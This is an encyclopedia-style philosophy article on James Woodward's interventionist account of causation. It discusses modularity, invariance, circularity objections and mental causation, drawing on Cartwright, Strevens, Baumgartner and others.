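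In *Robustness and Modularity*, Trey Boone points out that modularity appears to conflict with the ability of some systems to keep a function going when something disturbs the parts that support it. The backup gene is an example, because disabling the main gene switches the backup on. The conflict seems to disappear once the variable set includes the backup. One of the system's equations then describes how the backup responds to the main gene, and an intervention on the main gene leaves that equation intact.

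These examples reflect a disagreement about what causal equations are for. Cartwright thinks they are meant to list the causes of an effect and state how it depends on them. She treats what would happen if one of the equations stopped holding as a separate question. She even accepts that a correct causal equation stays correct when we replace a variable in it with that variable's own causes, which is how *Z* = 11*X* + *T* came from *Z* = 3*X* + 4*Y* + *V*. Woodward replies that she offers no account of what it means to be a cause that would let us separate the two questions. He also points out that people often learn how something works by disabling one part and watching the others. This teaches us about the original system only if the other parts keep working much as before.

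Cartwright also suspects that defenders of modularity treat a convenient test for causes as a condition that all causes must meet. Drug trials show that researchers can do without the test, since they use dummy pills to make the placebo effect equal in both groups rather than to remove it. Woodward agrees that this is good practice, but regards it as an indirect way of learning what an intervention on the drug alone would do. If the drug works only in patients who believe they are taking it, researchers using this method will attribute to the drug alone a benefit that requires both the drug and the belief.

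By 2008 Woodward had softened his position. He allowed that there may be real exceptions to modularity, and suggested treating it as a reliable default, like the visual system's assumption that light comes from above, which is usually true but sometimes produces illusions. Cartwright does not want to discard modularity, and thinks that asking what an intervention would do makes good sense in modular systems. But she holds that modularity generally fails, not just that it has exceptions. Woodward replies that her examples, even if one accepts them all, fall well short of showing this.

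Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, also tried to prove that one can't give up the causal Markov condition without giving up the view that causes are means of manipulating their effects. Many methods for inferring causes from statistics rely on this condition, which holds that once one knows a variable's direct causes, no other variable except its own effects carries further information about it. For example, anyone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the coming storm from the barometer. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, replies that their proof is invalid and that its premise concerns a way of testing for causes, not the use of causes to manipulate effects.

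### Invariance

All three definitions of a cause require only that *some* intervention on *X* would change *Y*. Pushing a heavy door therefore counts as a cause of its opening, even if a light push would leave it shut. The bare claim that *X* causes *Y* thus conveys very little, as Woodward and Cartwright agree. People usually want to know which changes to *X* would change *Y*, and by how much.

Woodward uses invariance to supply this information. A relationship between *X* and *Y* is invariant if it would continue to hold under some range of interventions on *X*, meaning that it correctly describes the value *Y* would take if someone set *X* to the values in that range.

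Hooke's law for springs, *F* = −*kX*, is a good example. *X* is how far someone stretches the spring, *F* is the force with which it pulls back, and *k* is its stiffness. The minus sign shows that the force opposes the stretch. Suppose that a spring pulls back with 2 newtons for every centimetre, up to a stretch of 10 centimetres. Stretching it by 3 centimetres produces a force of 6 newtons, and stretching it by 5 produces 10. But stretching it by 30 centimetres breaks it, and the equation no longer holds.

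Pearl and Cartwright don't count stretching the spring until it breaks as an intervention on its length, because this destroys the mechanism that connects stretch and force. Woodward does count it, but as an intervention outside the range over which Hooke's law is invariant. The broken spring doesn't show that stretching never caused the force, since smaller stretches would have changed the force. On Woodward's approach, an experimenter discovers both the equation relating stretch to force and its limits by pulling on an unfamiliar spring.

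Invariance therefore comes in degrees. A spring that obeys the equation up to 50 centimetres has a more invariant relationship between stretch and force than one that obeys it up to 10. Woodward adds that some changes matter more than others, so the degree of invariance doesn't depend only on the size of the range. To be causal, a relationship must hold under at least some interventions. The correlation between barometer readings and storms breaks down under any intervention on the reading, so it is not causal.

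Woodward proposed in 2000 that invariance makes a generalization explanatory, and that a generalization can be invariant even if it has exceptions or holds only for a limited time and place. Many philosophers understand laws of nature as having no exceptions. On that view, Hooke's law and most generalizations in biology and economics aren't strictly laws. Philosophers who think that explanations need laws must then either deny that these sciences explain much or protect their generalizations with a phrase such as "other things being equal". Hall finds Woodward's proposal persuasive and agrees that scientists are looking for invariant relationships more than for laws.

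### Changing the background

A relationship can hold for every setting of *X* and still depend on unusual background conditions. In his account of Woodward's theory, Hall separates stability under changes to a relationship's own variables from stability under changes to its background. A relationship that fails under all changes to its own variables explains nothing. One that survives such changes explains something even if a slight change in the background would break it, though scientists will naturally look for a more stable one.

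*Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward 2006) illustrates the importance of the environment with two ways of breaking a bottle. In one, Suzy throws a rock at it. The bottle would still have shattered if she had thrown a little earlier, if she and the bottle had both been ten feet to the right, or if the day had been somewhat warmer. In the other, Billy has promised to throw a rock if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches, he throws and the bottle breaks. The shattering depends on Suzy's action in both cases, yet it sounds odd to say that scratching her nose broke the bottle. Woodward attributes much of this oddness to the fact that the shattering would not have depended on the scratch if Billy had made no promise or had stayed at home. Describing the intermediate steps makes the claim easier to accept, because each step is less sensitive to changes in circumstances than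 the overall connection is.

Some people will deny that Suzy's scratching caused the shattering, while others will call the claim true but misleading. Woodward argues that both groups are responding to the fragility of the relationship, which is a matter of degree. He does not conclude that fragile relationships aren't causal.

In *Causation with a Human Face* (2021), Woodward connects these ideas with experiments on how people make causal judgments. In a commentary on this work, *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, Joshua Knobe describes Samantha, who has genes for dark skin and never learns to read because her society denies schooling to people with dark skin. In that society, an intervention on her genes would change whether she can read, so the genes meet Woodward's minimal condition for a cause. Most people would still refuse to say that her genes caused her illiteracy.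 Woodward's explanation is that the connection between the two would not exist in a society without racism.

The example also matters for genetics, where heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait is associated with variation in genes. Woodward notes that in Samantha's society the heritability of illiteracy would be close to 1, the highest possible value. It would be high because heritability does not depend on whether the connection between genes and illiteracy would survive a change in society, which is much of what people want to know when they ask whether a trait is genetic.

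Nobody can consider every possible change to the background, so it matters which ones people think of. Knobe reports that, in experiments, people are drawn to probable changes and also to changes they regard as good, even when they think these very unlikely. For example, someone may be sure that Samantha's society will stay racist and still judge her case by imagining that society without racism.

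Woodward accepts that moral values influence which changes people consider, and adds that a discipline's concerns can have a similar influence in science. But he denies that this makes invariance itself subjective. What people think of racism does not affect whether Samantha's genes would still keep her from reading if racism ended.

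## Objections that the theory is circular or rules out real causes

Woodward defines causes in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causes. He accepts that this is circular but argues that it is harmless, because his definition of "X causes Y" relies on causal facts other than whether X causes Y. For example, researchers might test a drug by tossing a coin to decide who takes it. They must know that the toss determines who takes the drug and can affect recovery only through the drug, but they don't need to know already whether the drug works.

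The theory also has substantive content, since it conflicts with its rivals. Suppose a patient dies because nobody gave her antibiotics. No energy passes from a missing drug to a patient, so anyone who thinks causes must transfer energy to their effects must deny that the omission caused her death. Woodward can say that it did, because an intervention that supplied the antibiotics would have saved her. Hall would still prefer a reductive account, but agrees that the circle is informative because the links between Woodward's notions constrain causal claims.

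In a 2007 review of *Making Things Happen*, the philosopher Michael Strevens argues that the definitions are still circular when followed further. Suppose that *A*, *B* and *C* are the only variables. *A* causes *B* only if something can serve as an intervention on *A*. The only candidate is *C*, so *C* must cause *A*. By the same reasoning, *C* causes *A* only if *B* causes *C*, and *B* causes *C* only if *A* causes *B*. Although each step explains one causal claim in terms of a different one, the last step returns to the claim that *A* causes *B*, which was the claim to be explained.

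Woodward can avoid this small circle, because an intervention need only be possible and can come from outside the three variables. But the outside variable must then cause *A*, which requires another possible intervention, and so on without end. In a 2004 review of the book, Clark Glymour called the definition "ill-founded, not circular". Gijsbers and de Bruin (2014), in *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, compare this complaint to one about defining natural numbers only by the rule that if *n* is a number, so is *n* + 1. The rule is true, but it doesn't yield any numbers until someone adds that 0 is a number. Woodward's definitions have a similar gap. If nothing could cause anything, there could be no interventions, so nothing would count as a cause and the definitions would still hold.

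Gijsbers and de Bruin nevertheless think the definition could capture what "cause" means. They give the example of defining a law as a rule made by the legislature, and the legislature as the body that the laws authorise to make laws. These definitions don't settle which law came first, but they may still fully capture the concept of a law. The dispute is therefore over whether a definition must provide a way to pick out its first instances. Lewis's reductive definition would have to, but Woodward never promised a reductive definition. In *Response to Strevens* (2008), Woodward adds that by "definition" he did not mean that causation metaphysically depends on interventions.

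### Salt, water and wine

Strevens also objected in 2007 that Woodward made contributing causes relative to a variable set, so that whether X causes Y seems to depend on which variables someone chooses to consider. In his example, a careless experimenter tests whether bottled water causes heart disease by feeding people salty food so that they drink more of it. The salt hardens their arteries, so heart disease rises along with water drinking. According to Strevens, if the variable set leaves out the arteries, it doesn't show that the salt affects the heart by another route. The salt then counts as an intervention on water drinking, and the water counts as a cause of heart disease. If the arteries are added, the set shows the other route, and the water no longer counts as a cause.

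Woodward replied that his original definition gives the conditions for correctly *representing* X as a cause relative to a set of variables. X is a cause without qualification if this representation is correct relative to at least one set. The pesticide in the orchard is therefore a contributing cause of the harvest even if the farmer has never thought about bees, because there is a set that includes them.

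This works only if enlarging a set of variables never turns a cause into a non-cause. Otherwise one badly chosen set would be enough to make bottled water a cause of heart disease, even if the water were not a cause relative to any fuller set. Strevens argued in 2008 that enlarging a set can turn a cause into a non-cause, and McCain sets out Strevens's reasoning in *Interventionism Defended* (2015). Adding variables can reveal new causal relations. Something counts as an intervention only if certain causal relations are absent, such as a second route to the effect. An intervention can therefore stop counting as one when the set grows, and a cause that counted as a cause because of that intervention can stop counting as one too.

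McCain denies that a cause can lose its status in this way. He argues that the salt was never an intervention, even relative to a set containing only salt, bottled water and heart disease. Suppose the experimenter locks people in a room with salty food, a fixed amount of bottled water and nothing else to drink. Those who eat more salt will get more heart disease, although everyone drinks the same amount of water. Salt is therefore a direct cause of heart disease relative to that set, so it cannot be an intervention on the water.

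In a more complicated example from Strevens, salty food sometimes leads people to drink bottled water and sometimes red wine, but never both. The wine protects them enough to offset the harm that the salt does overall. But when the salt leads people to drink water, they drink no wine, so more water goes with more heart disease. Strevens thinks that only a set of variables that includes the wine or the arteries can show that the salt is not a proper intervention.

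McCain responds with the same locked room, but it is less convincing here because a room with only water to drink also keeps wine consumption at zero, and wine isn't in the set of variables. He also describes an experiment that fixes only water consumption: wine is available, but people have to drink so much water that they don't drink any wine. But if drinking water keeps people away from wine that would have protected them, bottled water does contribute to heart disease. The example then fails, though not for McCain's reason, because it contains no false cause that a larger set of variables could remove.

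He also argues that no other example of this kind could succeed, partly because adding variables can't reveal that an intervention has a second route to the effect. The orchard example suggests that it can, since the pesticide's two routes to the harvest show up only once the set of variables includes the bees. Routes that always cancel exactly don't threaten Woodward's theory, though, because they leave the effect unchanged and so can't make a useless variable look like a cause. Strevens needs routes that cancel overall but not in the cases where the manipulation works, which is why his example is so elaborate.

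Woodward has a simpler answer, which Baumgartner, in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, considers correct. The four conditions on an intervention concern causes without qualification, not causes relative to a set of variables. Since salt hardens the arteries, it is never an intervention on water drinking with respect to heart disease, no matter which variables are in the set. Strevens objects that the unqualified notion of a cause then appears in its own definition. He is right, but Woodward had already accepted this circularity, so the charge of relativity adds little to the charge of circularity.

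### How causal knowledge begins

Baumgartner argued in 2009 that even if Woodward's definition is correct, nobody could use it to identify a single cause in a finite number of steps. To show that the coin toss is an intervention on drug-taking, researchers must show that it causes people to take the drug. By Woodward's definition, this means that some intervention on the coin toss would change who takes the drug. Showing that this too is an intervention requires another intervention, and so on. The researchers must also check that the coin toss affects recovery only through the drug. To do so, they must block the route through the drug, which also takes an intervention and so starts a second series.

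Woodward had told Strevens that people already know enough about coin tosses to be confident that they are interventions. Baumgartner agrees, but asks how people know this. If they know it by applying Woodward's definition, the regress starts again. They might instead use a rule of thumb, as someone might judge whether a ring is gold by its price. But price is a good guide to gold only because chemists can test some rings directly and compare the results with the prices. Nobody can check a rule of thumb for causes in this way if applying Woodward's definition never ends. Baumgartner concludes that, since we are certain that coin tosses are interventions, we must understand causation in some other way.

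Baumgartner shows why it isn't enough for researchers to assume that some variable is an intervention variable. Suppose that *I*, *Y* and *Z* are correlated with one another only through a fourth variable, *X*. *X* might cause all three, or any one of the three might cause *X*, which then causes the other two. If researchers assume that *I* is an intervention variable for *X*, only the structure in which *I* causes *X* remains. But they could just as well assume this about *Y* or *Z*, and at most one of the three assumptions can be true.

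Gijsbers and de Bruin call this a problem of genesis, meaning a problem about how causal knowledge begins. They keep Woodward's definition and try to solve the problem by proposing that this knowledge begins with our own actions. Suppose a girl notices that apples fall when she kicks a tree, and that the sun sets when she yawns. She can kick the tree at odd times of day, and the apples still fall. She can also stop herself from yawning, and the sun still sets. She can learn from this without knowing what an intervention is, because she only needs to be able to act when she otherwise wouldn't.

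This works because our actions, especially those that break our habits, rarely share a common cause with their apparent effects. Exceptions are possible but very uncommon. For example, a neuroscientist might detect the brain state that leads you to raise your hand and use it to trigger a beep one second after your hand goes up. You would wrongly conclude that raising your hand caused the beep.

Someone who knows only the effects of actions has reason to look for other causes too. If kicking the tree makes apples fall, and fallen apples attract deer, it is useful to count the fall of the apples as a cause, although it isn't an action. Correlations are a poor guide to such causes, because common causes are widespread outside human action. One therefore has to look for changes that, like actions, are independent of the other influences on the effect, and Woodward's four conditions describe such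 changes. Gijsbers and de Bruin conclude that causing by acting is an earlier notion of causation that Woodward's improves on, rather than a rule of thumb to be checked against his definition.

Gijsbers and de Bruin also point to evidence from child development. Infants seem to grasp the connection between their own actions and the effects at about nine months. In one experiment, ten-month-olds who had practised pulling a cane to get a toy learned more readily from another person's cane-pulling than those who had only watched. But six-month-olds can already distinguish a collision in which one object seems to launch another from a similar scene with a delay or a gap. Gijsbers and de Bruin regard this as an ability to predict events, not yet an understanding of causes. The order in which these abilities appear fits their proposal, but it doesn't show that the later ones grew out of the knowledge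 of actions.

Baumgartner could reply that this concedes his point, because our first causal knowledge then rests on a notion that isn't Woodward's. The remaining disagreement is over whether that matters. People could recognise gold long before chemists defined it, and the chemists' definition kept most of the earlier judgments while correcting some. If Woodward's definition likewise keeps most of what we learn by acting and corrects some of it, it doesn't have to be the source of our first causal beliefs. Norton (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Causation*, takes a more sceptical, empiricist view of all such theories, arguing that causal metaphysics has added nothing factual to the relations science discovers and is at best a practically useful exercise in labelling.

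### Minds and brains

Woodward's definition also appears to imply that thoughts and feelings don't cause behaviour. Suppose that a thirsty woman reaches for a glass of water. Many philosophers, known as non-reductive physicalists, hold that her thirst supervenes on the state of her brain, meaning that her thirst could not differ without some difference in her brain, but deny that the two are identical. They believe that the brain state is sufficient to cause the reaching and that the thirst also causes it.

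Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, argues that this position is incompatible with Woodward's theory. An intervention on the woman's thirst must be independent of any cause of her reaching that bypasses the thirst. Her brain state is such a cause, because the thirst supervenes on it and isn't caused by it. But any change to her thirst comes with a change to her brain state, so no intervention on the thirst with respect to the reaching is possible, and on Woodward's theory the thirst therefore doesn't cause the reaching. Leaving the brain state out of the variable set doesn't help, because the conditions on an intervention don't depend on which variables are in the set.

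The argument also applies outside psychology. If it is sound, no property that supervenes on physical properties without being identical to them can cause what those physical properties cause. Baumgartner doesn't believe this conclusion, and he takes the argument to show a problem with either Woodward's theory or the claim that such properties are distinct from their physical bases.

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober had already argued in 2007 that one should hold fixed the common causes of the thirst and the reaching, but not the brain state on which the thirst supervenes, because the woman could not be in the same brain state without the thirst. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), Woodward likewise responds that the standard arguments against mental causes rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed.

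If a person's total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, nobody can change the total while holding both kinds fixed. This follows from arithmetic and doesn't show that the total has no effects. Holding a patient's wealth fixed in a drug trial makes sense because wealth and drug-taking can vary separately. Thirst can't vary separately from the brain state that underlies it, so that reason for holding the brain state fixed doesn't apply.

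Baumgartner responds that Shapiro and Sober are no longer using the definition in *Making Things Happen*. In *The Logical Form of Interventionism* he distinguishes four readings of Woodward's definition of a direct cause and applies each to three claims: that everything causes itself, that a mental state causes a physical event, and that one mental state causes another. The table applies his results to thirst, with annoyance as the second mental state, on the assumption that the woman becomes annoyed whenever someone makes her thirsty.

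| Reading of "X causes Y" | Everything causes itself | Thirst causes reaching | Thirst causes annoyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| If an intervention on X occurs with all else fixed, Y changes (true by default if this can't happen) | True | True | True |
| An intervention on X is possible, and Y changes if all else is fixed (true by default if all else can't be fixed) | False | False | True |
| An intervention on X with all else fixed is possible, and Y changes | False | False | False |
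| As above, but if no such intervention is possible, the claim is meaningless | Meaningless | Meaningless | Meaningless |

On the second reading, the result for thirst and annoyance differs from the result for thirst and reaching because the brain state underlying the thirst causes the brain state underlying the annoyance, but not the annoyance itself. An intervention on thirst with respect to annoyance may therefore change the brain state underlying the thirst. Non-reductive physicalists want the first claim to be false and the other two to be true, but none of the readings gives that result.

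Baumgartner thinks Woodward intended the third reading in 2003 and had moved to the fourth by 2008, when he wrote that a causal claim is "illegitimate or ill-defined" if the interventions associated with it are impossible. The fourth reading avoids the conclusion that thirst is causally idle, but only by making it meaningless to call thirst a cause of reaching. Baumgartner also considers a milder version, on which Woodward's theory does not settle such cases and another theory has to. That version is little help to anyone who hoped to use interventions to show that mental states have physical effects.

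The more promising revision makes an exception for supervenience, so that an intervention on the thirst may also change the brain state. Baumgartner grants that the revised theory is compatible with mental causes, but objects that it provides no way to establish that they exist. Any experiment that changes the woman's thirst also changes her brain, so if she stops reaching for the glass, the change in her brain might be wholly responsible.

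This objection is decisive if a mental cause must contribute something beyond what the brain contributes, which Shapiro and Sober deny. On their view, experiments don't have to separate the thirst from the brain state, but can still test whether it matters how the brain produces the thirst. If every brain state that amounts to the same thirst leads to the same reaching, anyone who wants to control the reaching need only know about the thirst. Total cholesterol would do badly on this test, because raising it through LDL affects the heart differently from raising it through HDL.

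More recent work on this argument uses statistical methods associated with the causal Markov condition. Alexander Gebharter argued that these methods support the case against mental causes, because once we know the state of the woman's brain, we learn nothing more from her thirst about whether she will reach. Reuben Stern and Benjamin Eva (2023) reply that this conclusion depends on unmotivated assumptions about how the methods bear on causal relevance, and they develop a version of the methods for systems described at several levels.
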